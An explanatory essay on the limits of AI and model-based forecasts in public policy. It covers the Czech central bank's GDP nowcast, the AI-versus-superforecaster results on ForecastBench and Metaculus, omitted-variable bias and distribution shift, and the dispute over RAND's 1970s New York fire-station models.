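# Relying on AI forecasts in policy when the model has left something out

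## What an AI forecast is and what it can leave out

An AI forecast is a trained model's prediction of a future quantity or event, usually given with a probability or a range. Central banks and weather services already use such forecasts, and other parts of government have begun to try them. The model works from the information its builders gave it, which may be economic data, a map of the atmosphere or the news it can find online. Anything else that affects the outcome is an omitted factor. Every forecast has omitted factors, and most of them hardly matter, but policymakers can't tell from the number alone whether an omitted factor is trivial or decisive.

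The Czech National Bank uses an AI forecast to help set interest rates. It raised its base rate to 4.0% in 2026, according to e15's *Česká ekonomika poroste pomaleji, než OECD čekala*. To choose a rate, the bank needs to know how fast the economy is growing now, but the official figure for gross domestic product (GDP) arrives only after the quarter ends. A machine-learning model therefore produces a single figure for GDP growth in the current quarter, an estimate economists call a nowcast. The bank's governor, Aleš Michl, described the method in the bank's *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, a lecture at Kyoto University, and EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) gives the figures. Since 2023 the bank has fed the model dozens of early indicators, including electricity consumption and truck traffic. The bank's economists combine the results of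 all its models with their own judgment, and the Bank Board sets the rate.

The bank also ran the model on its own, without adjustments, and compared its forecasts with those the economists made on the same day from the same data. The economists missed by 0.21 percentage points on average and the model by 0.22. Michl expects the model to become more accurate than the economists soon. The comparison began in 2023, so it covers fifteen quarters at most, too few for a gap of 0.01 points to mean anything. The economists also drew on all the bank's models, presumably including this one, so the comparison doesn't fully separate their judgment from the model's output. If the errors are in quarter-on-quarter growth, both are also large relative to growth itself. Newstream's *Česká ekonomika příští rok zrychlí. Ale za cenu vyšší inflace a dluhů* (2026) reported that the bank forecasts growth of 1.7%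 for 2026, or roughly 0.4% a quarter. In that case, when a briefing puts quarterly growth at 0.4%, the actual figure could easily be 0.2% or 0.6%.

The nowcast is one input among many. Neither EconoTimes' account nor the summary in the Czech National Bank's *Governor's speeches and interviews* links it to a particular rate decision.

### Tables, weather and language models

The Czech model is a random forest, a standard method for data in rows and columns. Here there is, in effect, a row for each past quarter and a column for each indicator. The forest combines 1,000 simple models, each of which uses a random part of the data. In the usual version, each simple model is a decision tree, which sorts past quarters into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether electricity use rose by more than 1%. The tree then predicts the average growth of the group that the current quarter falls into,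 and the forest averages the trees' predictions. An indicator with no column therefore has no effect on the forecast. Because every prediction is an average of past growth rates, the forest also cannot predict a slump deeper than any in its data. Some versions predict a whole distribution instead of one number. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for the same bank.

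An AI weather model takes in the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at points on a global grid and at several heights, and predicts their values a few hours later. Its builders train it on decades of reconstructed past weather. To forecast next week, they feed its predictions back in repeatedly. Running it many times from slightly different starting points gives a range of forecasts. The model represents only weather, but a flood plan also depends on whether a dam operator is about to release water and whether the town downstream has a working siren.

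The third kind of system, usually called an AI forecaster, is built around a large language model. It takes a question, with a rule for what will count as a yes and by when, gathers evidence, and returns a probability or a range. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the typical one as a frontier model such as ChatGPT or Claude plus a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process. The evidence can be almost any text or data, and some firms add material that the public models cannot easily reach. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Mantic, a British startup, gives its system paywalled datasets.

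Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the task of such a system as estimating

P(Z = 1 | I)

where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and I is the information available strictly before the moment of decision. The notation makes it easy to see where an omission sits. A probability can be exactly right given I and still badly wrong for someone who knows a further fact.

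Language models are trained on a wide range of text, but Xu and colleagues find no good evidence that these models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised models do. They cite one study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Where language models do have an advantage, it comes from using evidence that is not yet reflected in the numbers, such as a policy announcement or an early outbreak report.

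### Which of these governments use

The Czech nowcast is a documented case of routine use, and it has an error record. Weather forecasting is the other clear case. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

The public record is much thinner for language-model forecasters. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that Mantic has worked for the British government, but did not say on what. This is some evidence that the government has used Mantic's forecasts, but not that they influenced a decision.

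A good deal of what circulates as government use is a trial or a plan:

- In February 2025 the Czech bank published an experiment with AI forecasts of inflation. In the Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* the researchers called it a "test and demonstration" and declined to draw firm conclusions. A video then presented it as a decision to adopt AI, which Lead Stories' *Czech Central Bank Did NOT Announce It Would Use AI To Forecast* (2025) corrected. The AI had matched or beaten professional analysts and the bank's own model in some periods. The bank also warned that nobody could easily tell which factors had driven the predictions, and that such models are less reliable on data unlike their training set.
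- The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has built a general-purpose model for economic series and described it in *BISTRO* (2026). That is a tool on offer, and it does not show that any central bank has acted on its output.
- Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and its Met Office "are to collaborate" on AI weather forecasting for countries exposed to extreme weather, as Hunt (2026), in *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks*, reported in June. This was an announcement of future work.

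### How accurate AI forecasters are

The usual yardstick for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so a forecaster with any skill should come in below that.

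The current argument centres on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from published series such as share prices or conflict counts. The other half are "market questions", which come from public forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and values from 0.14 to 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. With p-values this high, the data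 cannot distinguish the systems from superforecasters, but that does not establish that they are equally accurate.

In September, the economist Tim Harford gave forecasters' scores on ForecastBench's index in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, the Arabic version of a column. On this index, 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% earns 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI 68.8, members of the public 62.8, and language models without special preparation a little above 61.

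FRI's most important caveat to its claim is that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*, which argued this point most strongly. The 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right that matching the 2024 forecasters does not show that AI can match a working team.

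Its complaint about copying market prices matters more for policy. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions, and an earlier FRI analysis found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with public code, compared each entry with submitting that price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better after correction for multiple tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. FRI's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the market index without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price would have scored 70.9.

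The leading systems have research tools that those baselines lack, so they probably lose less accuracy without a market price. The superforecasters also saw the prices. But a ministry that wants to know whether a new benefit rule will overload its local offices has no market price to give the system, so a score that depends on one is a poor guide to how well the system will answer that question.

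Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system matched the market by relying heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 rate cut, keeping their probability of a cut at 100% while the AI's fell below 90%. Their advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the Brier score penalty for a 90% forecast is only 0.01 if the event happens. A 100% forecast carries a penalty of 1 if the event doesn't happen.

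Results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, are useful because they compare AI systems with fresh human opponents. Good Judgment quoted Metaculus as saying that its professional forecasters lead the bots "by a large margin", but newer results show that this is out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The margin had been 20.03 points a year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places. In the separate Metaculus Cup, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, though a year before he had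 written that they could not compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he had published the earlier, sceptical view under his own name.

On well-specified public questions that resolve within months, the best AI forecasters are probably about as good as strong human forecasters. It is much less clear how well they do on the questions officials ask. Good Judgment says it has not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it concedes that its sample is small. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the main thing still to learn is how accuracy falls on unfamiliar kinds of question. It also notes that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts (what happens if some event occurs). FRI promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results from it seem to have appeared by the start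 of December.

### A good average and an unusual case

Even if officials knew which AI system was more accurate on average, they couldn't be sure it was the better one for the single case they have to decide. Suppose system A answers 1,000 questions. On 990 of them it averages a Brier score of 0.08, where lower is better. On the other ten, it misses a decisive factor and gives a 95% probability to something that doesn't happen, scoring about 0.90 each time. Its overall average is 0.088. System B scores 0.09 on every question, including those ten. A would rank above B on average score, even though it scores about ten times worse on the ten unusual questions.

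Such failures are probably hard to detect with real test sets. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders were already nearly certain of the answers. The Czech record covers at most fifteen quarters and may not include a very unusual one.

There is also some direct evidence that the ranking of forecasting models changes with conditions. André, Bessec and Goulby (2025), in *LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth*, compared language models with the models that the Banque de France uses for French growth. The bank's models did better in stable periods, and the language models did better in exceptional episodes such as the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic result may overstate the language models' ability, because a model whose training text runs past 2020 may already contain the outcome, an advantage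 it would not have in the next crisis. Xu and colleagues call this problem parametric leakage.

In 990 of the 1,000 cases, system A had nothing important missing, so an official who set its forecast aside whenever a case felt special would mostly be discarding good forecasts. To do better than A, the official has to be able to identify the ten cases in which something important was missing.

### Who knows what is missing

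Whether anyone can pick them out depends a great deal on who, if anyone, knows about the missing factor.

Sometimes a person close to the decision has local knowledge, a relevant fact that the model was never given. Michl, in *Governor's Lecture at MIT*, gives an example from 2022, when the Czech central bank used a conventional theory-based model and no AI. The model's projections left out that Czech companies had begun to borrow in euros instead of korunas because euro interest rates were much lower. A Czech rate rise affects a company less if its loan is in euros, so the bank's main tool had weakened. The board knew this, distrusted the projections, held the rate at 7% and pressed for a strong koruna. Inflation later came down, but it fell across Europe in those years, so the outcome does not prove that the omission was decisive or that the board was right to override the projections.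 To catch an omission like this, someone has to know both the fact and that the model lacks it, but the people who know one often work in a different office from the people who know the other.

A known omission is a factor that the modellers were aware of and left out because they had no data or no theory for it. For example, statisticians publish early GDP figures before much of the information on services has come in, and the final figures can take up to three years. Any model that learns from the early figures will lack that information too. *GDP nowcasting power of PMI news releases using ChatGPT* describes one way to fill part of this gap. The researchers used ChatGPT to score the tone of the written commentary that accompanies the purchasing managers' index, a business survey. Adding the scores improved GDP forecasts, and the researchers credit the gain to stories and sector detail,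 especially on services, that the first GDP estimate does not fully capture. The modellers already know about an omission of this kind, and other people can learn of it provided the modellers wrote it down and the briefing includes their note.

The hardest case is an unconceived factor, one that is missing from the model and that no one involved has thought of. We can give examples only in hindsight. In the early 1980s, atmospheric models predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would thin the ozone layer slowly. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had dropped by roughly a third. The models lacked chemical reactions that occur on the surfaces of cloud particles high over the pole, which the modellers had not considered.

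A factor does not belong in this class just because it surprised forecasters. Planners had worried about the Strait of Hormuz for decades before the 2026 war around the Persian Gulf, which has disrupted oil shipments through the strait. Newstream nonetheless calls the war a typical black swan. Forecasters who missed the war had given too little weight to something they could have named, and when they did add it to their forecasts, they expected it to end within weeks. In the ozone case, the people who built the models would not have found the missing reactions through any review of the inputs. The first sign of those reactions was a measurement that the forecast could not explain.

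## How a missing factor makes a forecast wrong

A forecast can leave out an important factor and still be right for years, as long as that factor keeps moving in step with something the model includes. The model attributes the missing factor's effect to the included one, a distortion statisticians call omitted-variable bias. The forecast starts to go wrong when the two stop moving together.

Suppose a health ministry wants to forecast extra hospital admissions on hot days. Heat sends people to hospital, and so do power cuts, which stop fans and medical equipment at home. Measure everything relative to what is normal for the season:

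- Y is the number of extra admissions that day
- X is the number of degrees above normal
- Z is the number of extra hours of power cuts

The true equation for admissions is Y = bX + cZ + noise, where Y is the number of admissions, X is the temperature, Z is the hours of power cuts, b = 2 and c = 3. Each extra degree adds two admissions, and each extra hour of power cuts adds three. The noise is everything else that affects admissions, and it is unrelated to temperature or power cuts. The ministry's model uses temperature but has no data on power cuts.

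Power cuts tend to come with heat, because air conditioners strain the grid. Each extra degree brings d = 0.5 extra hours on average, so Z = dX + other variation. Putting that into the first equation gives:

Y = bX + c(dX + other variation) + noise

Y = (b + cd)X + c(other variation) + noise

A model that has only X therefore learns a slope of b + cd, which is 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. On a day ten degrees above normal, it forecasts 35 extra admissions. This forecast is right on average, because the heat itself causes 20 and the five hours of power cuts that usually come with it cause another 15.

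Now suppose the grid operator strengthens its lines, and heat no longer causes power cuts. The true average at ten degrees above normal falls to 20, but the model still forecasts 35, so the ministry staffs its wards for 15 more patients than arrive. If the grid had instead decayed until each degree brought a full hour of power cuts, the average would have risen to 50 and the wards would have been 15 beds short. Either change is a distribution shift, which means that the relevant quantities are related differently in the case being forecast than in the model's data.

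Before the shift, the omission only made the forecasts less precise. Say the noise has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 4 admissions, and power cuts typically differ by 2 hours from the level expected at that temperature. A model with both factors typically misses by 4. The temperature-only model misses by √(4² + (3 × 2)²), or about 7.2. Its slope of 3.5 is also the best a temperature-only model can use. The effect of heat alone is 2, but a model that used 2 and ignored power cuts would forecast 20 admissions on days that average 35.

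When a forecast leaves out a factor, an official needs to know both whether the factor affects the outcome and whether it still varies with the model's inputs as it did in the training data.

### Why a test on past data misses it

Modellers usually check a model by fitting it to part of the data and comparing its forecasts with the rest. Suppose the ministry sets aside a random fifth of the days from the same ten summers for this check. Power cuts rose by half an hour per degree on those days too, so the temperature-only model is right on average and typically misses by 7.2, exactly as it did on the days used to fit it. The check therefore does not reveal that a factor is missing.

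Holding out the most recent summer instead helps only if the grid had already changed by then. More data from the old grid doesn't help, because it brings the estimated slope closer to 3.5, not 2. A more flexible method doesn't help either, because a random forest or a neural network given only temperature would learn the average number of admissions at each temperature, which includes admissions due to power cuts.

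The forecast's stated range doesn't protect the ministry either. If the ministry builds the range from past errors, two standard deviations each way, the range for a very hot day runs from about 21 to 49. Once heat and power cuts stop occurring together, very hot days average 20, and about half of them fall below the range.

Governments that buy a model face this problem from the first day, since the seller usually built it on data from somewhere else. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that courts, hospitals and welfare offices that buy automated systems often cannot rely on a vendor's accuracy figures to predict how well a model will work in their own setting. One of their examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is widely used in hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. When outside researchers tested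 it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Those figures don't establish that a missing factor was to blame, but they give hospitals a good reason to test such a model on their own patients.

### An outcome missing from the list

Sometimes a forecast goes wrong because it leaves out a possible outcome. Suppose an AI forecaster has to predict which of three firms will win a government contract, and nobody has listed the possibility that the government cancels the tender. The true chance of cancellation is 20%. The forecaster has the firms' relative chances right, but its probabilities have to add up to 100%, so it divides the missing 20% among the three firms.

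| Outcome | Stated probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A wins | 50% | 40% |
| Firm B wins | 30% | 24% |
| Firm C wins | 20% | 16% |
| Government cancels the tender | not listed | 20% |

In general, if the missing outcome has probability m, every stated probability is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − m), which is 1.25 here. This error makes no difference to an official who only wants to know which firm to meet first, because A is still the most likely winner by the same ratio. It matters much more to an official deciding whether to shut down the old service, because the forecast implies that some firm is certain to take over, when there is a one in five chance that none will.

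A test can also miss this omission. If the testers drop every tender that ended without a winner, reasoning that the question had no valid answer, leaving out cancellation never lowers the forecaster's score.

When a forecast adds up the chances of several possible causes, leaving one out makes the total too low. Suppose someone estimates the chance that a port will close next month by adding 3% for a storm and 2% for a strike, which gives 5%. If there is also a 2% chance that a cyberattack will close it, the answer should be about 7%.

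Forecasts of quantities can have the same gap. If a version of the Czech nowcasting forest built a full set of probabilities from past quarters, it would give zero probability to a slump deeper than any in those quarters.

### Factors that matter only in combination

A model can also include every relevant factor and still leave out how they combine. In the hospital example, the ministry might now have data on both heat and power cuts. But power cuts do more harm when it is very hot, and this interaction, as statisticians call it, adds 0.2 × X × Z to admissions.

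- On a mild day (X = 1, Z = 1), heat and power cuts separately bring 5 admissions and the interaction adds 0.2.
- On a severe day (X = 10, Z = 10), they separately bring 50 and the interaction adds 20.

With noise of 4 admissions a day, nobody could detect the 0.2. If severe days are rare, the model has few examples from which to learn about the 20, and missing it hardly affects the average error in a test. The Czech bank's model had this type of omission in 2022. It left out euro loans, but the effect of a rate rise depended on how much companies had borrowed in euros.

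### New York's fire-station models

It can be hard to establish whether a missing factor did any damage, even decades later. For example, people still disagree about what New York City's fire-station models of the 1970s left out, what the city did with them and whether the result was a disaster.

The number of fire alarms in the city doubled between 1964 and 1970, and hiring nearly 1,400 firefighters had not been enough. In 1968 the city brought in the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute. RAND built formulas and computer simulations to predict how travel times would change if the city moved or closed fire companies, the crews that each operate an engine or a ladder truck. Although these models weren't AI, RAND fitted them to data and officials used the predictions to help make decisions, so the same kinds of omission could affect them.

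The best-known criticism of the models is the journalist Joe Flood's book *The Fires*. The most detailed defence is Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, an undated page-by-page reply. Wolfe is a relative of John O'Hagan, who ran the fire department as chief and then as commissioner, and her reply is partly a defence of him. It is still useful because she quotes RAND's reports and the court papers at length.

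RAND used travel time as its main measure of fire protection. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, published in 1975, sets out the basic model. On a short run, an engine speeds up and then brakes before it reaches cruising speed. On a long run, it cruises in between. If D is the distance, a the acceleration and v the cruising speed, the average time T is:

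- on a short run, T = 2√(D/a)
- on a long run, T = v/a + D/v

RAND estimated a and v from a field experiment in which crews timed their runs with stopwatches. Kolesar (1975), in *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times*, then gave a formula for a whole region:

average travel time = α + β[A/(n − λS)]^γ

Here A is the region's area, n the number of engines stationed there, λ the rate of alarms and S the average time engines spend on each alarm. So λS is the average number of busy engines, and n − λS is the average number free to respond. The constants α, β and γ come from New York data. According to RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974), the city had based recent changes in its fire companies partly on this analysis.

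The regional formula has no term for traffic, but its fitted constants include traffic's average effect because the crews drove through traffic while they timed their runs. The slope of 3.5 included the effect of power cuts in the same way. The omission would matter if traffic on the runs RAND timed differed from traffic on the runs the closures affected.

### How much traffic mattered

RAND measured the effect of traffic and decided that it was small enough to ignore. The 1975 paper reports that regional traffic and the hour of day had "only minor effects" on average speeds, and the fuller report that Wolfe quotes put the largest reduction at about 20%, between 8 and 9 in the morning. Flood overstated this finding by writing, in a passage that Wolfe also quotes, that RAND had concluded that "traffic played no role in response time".

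A 20% drop in speed may not be small, since it turns a four-minute run into a five-minute one. According to *Burning Down the City*, Process Control Newsletter's notes for a podcast with Flood, one minute could decide whether a single building or a whole block burned when buildings had a shared "cockloft", a space under the roof. The notes are promotional and offer no data for this, but if the claim is even roughly right, a delay that looks minor as an average could have greatly increased the damage on some streets.

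RAND's own equations also give a reason to think closures could make traffic matter more. The equation for short runs does not include cruising speed, so traffic would barely affect these runs if it mainly lowers cruising speed. On a long run, a 20% cut in cruising speed raises the D/v part of the time by 25%. Closing a station turns some short runs into long ones, so measurements taken before the closures might understate how much traffic would slow crews afterwards.

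The stopwatch data also had problems. Evanometrica's *What the New York City Fire Epidemic Can Teach Today's Analysts* (2015), a review of the book by a graduate of RAND's graduate school, relays what firefighters later told Flood. Some had recorded slow times hoping to get more resources, and others had shaded their times because they feared punishment for being slow. Wolfe replies that RAND threw out faulty times. That would remove obviously wrong times, but probably not one a crew had stretched by thirty seconds.

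Wolfe also explains that RAND recruited moderately busy companies because the paperwork would have overburdened the busiest ones, and timed only runs that began at a firehouse because others were hard to measure. Both choices were understandable, but they left the experiment with the least data on the busiest companies, where a mistake would probably do the most harm. RAND did have records of every alarm since 1962 and a separate simulation of the Bronx, which would have filled part of the gap.

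The main question is whether better traffic data would have changed which stations closed. Suppose closing station A adds 1.0 minute to travel times nearby and closing station B adds 1.2, so the city closes A. If traffic makes every run 25% longer, the figures become 1.25 and 1.5. Leaving out a traffic effect that is the same everywhere makes the predicted delays too short but doesn't change the ranking, so closing A is still the better choice. If traffic slows only the streets around A, the figures become 1.25 and 1.2, and the city has closed the wrong station. Evanometrica leaves open whether more accurate times would have led to different closures, which seems right on the evidence so far. It also reports that RAND's researchers stand by their work.

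### Averages and busy evenings

Flood also criticizes RAND for judging closures by average response time, when it is the rare slow response that kills people. Kolesar's formula can show how much this matters. Suppose a region has 20 engines, α is zero and γ is assumed to be one half, so that travel time follows a square root. The city then removes two engines.

- At a quiet hour with 2 engines busy, the number free falls from 18 to 16, and travel time rises by about 6%.
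- On an evening with 16 busy, the number free falls from 4 to 2, and travel time rises by about 41%.

The formula includes the interaction between closures and workload, but a planner would see it only by entering the alarm rate for a busy evening, because the daily average would give a figure much closer to 6%. Wolfe quotes an article by O'Hagan that describes simulations at both medium and high alarm rates, but O'Hagan was writing about special units for peak hours, so the quotation doesn't establish that the department checked each closure this way.

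Through modelling, RAND also found an interaction that experienced fire officers had missed. In 1967 the department added a new company, Engine 85, to the South Bronx firehouse of Engine 82, expecting to halve Engine 82's workload. A year later Engine 82 was still the busiest company in the city and Engine 85 was the second busiest. Alarms had risen everywhere, but RAND found another cause in the dispatching rules. Dispatchers sent the closest companies, and they sent three engines to each alarm if three were available. At busy times often only one had been available, so they used Engine 85 mostly as an unneeded second or third engine. It would have been a mistake to override the model based on the officers' intuition that more engines must mean less work for each.

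Flood argues that RAND wrongly dismissed such backup companies as a waste because they were sent out on false alarms. Wolfe says RAND never blamed false alarms and never proposed abolishing the companies. Her claim about false alarms is weak because, according to the 1974 RAND report she quotes, the new engine went mainly to "trash fires and false alarms". But the remedy RAND describes there is to send fewer companies at first to alarms that are probably minor, not to close stations.

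According to Evanometrica's summary, Flood also says the model would never move a station from a rich neighbourhood to a poor one. If so, the rule was a serious constraint in a city where poor areas had the most fires. But Wolfe traced Flood's claim to a RAND report on neighbouring Yonkers and could not find the passage he quotes in it. She adds that the report recommended putting more resources in the busiest part of Yonkers.

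### What the city closed

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others. The two sides' accounts of the whole decade are harder to reconcile. Flood counts 34 closures among the busiest units, in neighbourhoods with many fires. Wolfe concentrates on 12 backup companies and finds that the city closed seven and moved five, only one of them by more than a mile.

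By her account, the later cuts went as follows:

- In 1974 the mayor, Abraham Beame, announced twelve closures, and O'Hagan persuaded him to accept eight, with savings elsewhere.
- In July 1975, at the height of the city's financial crisis, 21 companies closed, and all of them reopened within about two weeks. Flood says that 26 closed and that many stayed shut for longer.
- In November 1975 another seven closed, none of them in the Bronx.

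Wolfe's strongest figure, that the Bronx gained ten fire companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977, is less reassuring than it looks because the period includes the expansion of the late 1960s, before the cuts began. Demand also kept rising. The department answered 239,318 alarms in 1969, and by Wolfe's own account annual calls passed 450,000 in the mid-1970s. Even with the same number of companies, each would have had far more to do.

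It is also unclear how much the models influenced the choice. RAND said its simulations described the effects of proposed changes and did not recommend any, and Wolfe stresses that RAND staff were not present when the department decided. But the 1974 court papers she cites show that officials chose companies by how close other companies were and how fast those could respond. RAND's models supplied that kind of prediction, and RAND said the city had relied on them in part. The unions sued in 1972 and 1974, claiming that the cuts targeted minority neighbourhoods. Judges refused to halt the cuts while the cases continued, and the unions later dropped both cases, so neither produced a final ruling.

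### Whether the closures caused the fires

Penguin Random House, Flood's publisher, makes one of the strongest claims, that the fires displaced more than 600,000 people, "all thanks to" a withdrawal of fire protection based on RAND's models. Wallace and Wallace, two epidemiologists who have criticised the models since the 1970s, say in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017) that RAND's recommendations were in large part to blame.

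Longer distances probably did some harm. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* used data on 115,000 building fires in New York between 1968 and 1970. In nine of the ten cases it examined, the estimated share of fires that were already serious when the first company arrived rose with the distance the company had travelled. Areas with longer distances may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that delay lets fires grow.

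Wolfe responds with data on fire deaths. The Wallaces projected 340 civilian deaths for 1976, but the actual number was 289, which counts against their model. One study she cites found that deaths per building fire fell from 0.0061 in 1958–1971 to 0.0054 in 1972–1978. This is weaker evidence than the failed projection, because if slow responses let fires spread to neighbouring buildings, the number of fires could also rise, and deaths per fire could fall even as more people lost their homes. Wolfe also says that GPS data recently confirmed RAND's travel-time study, but she names no source, so this claim is weak evidence.

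The main rival explanation is arson by landlords. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of the historian Bench Ansfield's book *Born in Flames* (2025), describes how a federal programme let owners insure run-down buildings for far more than they were worth. One Bronx landlord bought a building for $5,000 and insured it for more than 50 times that amount before hiring a man to burn it. Public housing, whose managers had no such incentive, largely escaped the fires. This is weak evidence on its own, because public housing may also have been harder to burn. Stronger evidence is that buildings the city took over for unpaid taxes mostly escaped too. They had been ordinary private housing and presumably depended on the same fire companies as their neighbours.

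The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* adds that tens of thousands of apartment buildings burned across the country in that decade. New York's closures can't explain fires in other cities.

Nobody has a firm figure for the share of fires that were arson. Wolfe reports that investigators confirmed between 3,600 and 4,600 arsons a year, which is 6% to 8% of the city's 56,810 building fires in 1976. Ansfield counts 13,752 verified arsons that year, or 24%. A fire chief estimated in 1977 that the share was 25% to 40%, assuming that many cases went uninvestigated.

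The closures could easily have made arson more destructive, since a fire set by a landlord also spreads further if the engine comes late. They probably made some fires worse, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they caused the whole wave. Traffic may not have been the most important factor missing from RAND's formula. The formula takes the alarm rate as given, but landlords' incentive to burn their buildings affected that rate. The closures may have affected it too, if fires spread further and people abandoned the blocks around them. In that case, the policy was changing one of the inputs to its own forecast.

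## Why forecasting the effect of a policy is harder

A model can forecast an outcome accurately and still predict poorly how a policy would change it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) explain the difference in *Prediction Policy Problems* with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, and even a perfect weather forecast wouldn't answer that.

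They put both decisions into one equation. If π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome, the benefit of doing a little more of the action is:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the action's direct payoff, which may depend on the outcome Y, since an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the action changes the outcome. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and a forecast of Y is enough to decide whether to carry one. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a rain dance is valuable only if it brings rain, so the decision to perform one depends entirely on ∂Y/∂X₀.

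Their main example of a decision that needs only prediction is hip and knee replacement. Patients take months to recover, so the operation does little good for someone who will soon die of something else. The researchers used claims from Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. In that period, 4.2% of all patients died. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the share was 44% according to the paper's table and 56% according to its text. A doctor doesn't need to know why these patients die to see that many of the operations were futile.

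A factor missing from the model can bias the estimated effect of a policy. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that reallocating operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year. But surgeons had not operated on those other patients. If doctors had passed over some of them because they looked frail, and the claims data don't record frailty, the model would underestimate their risk and exaggerate the benefit of reallocating the operations.

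Many public decisions need both kinds of knowledge. A school that wants to reduce dropout has to predict which students are at risk and know whether its help works. Liu and colleagues describe mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study suggested that Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout had little or no effect on students' success.

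The right number can also differ between the two kinds of decision. In the earlier hospital example, each extra degree came with 3.5 extra admissions, of which power cuts caused 1.5. The ministry should use 3.5 when staffing its wards. If it plans to protect people from one degree of heat and leave the grid as it is, it should expect to prevent only 2 admissions.

### Seeing an event and making it happen

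A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), gives the chance of an outcome Y if an event X occurs, whatever causes X. A causal forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), gives the chance of Y if someone makes X occur and changes nothing else.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference with American politics. Someone in 2025 asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy in 2026 turns voters against the Republican president's party and lasts into 2027. That forecast would be correct, but it wouldn't show that electing Democrats harms the economy.

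Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose the winner has no effect at all on the economy:

| Economy at the election | Chance | Chance Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 60% | 30% | 20% |

The Democrats win half the time, and 64% of their wins come in a bad economy. Only 16% of Republican wins do. So:

- P(bad 2027 | Democrats win) = 0.64 × 70% + 0.36 × 20% = 52%
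- P(bad 2027 | Republicans win) = 0.16 × 70% + 0.84 × 20% = 28%

If someone could choose the winner without changing anything else, the risk would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% for either party. The winner therefore has no effect on the risk, but a reader who took the difference between the two conditional forecasts as the effect of the election would think a Democratic win adds 24 percentage points.

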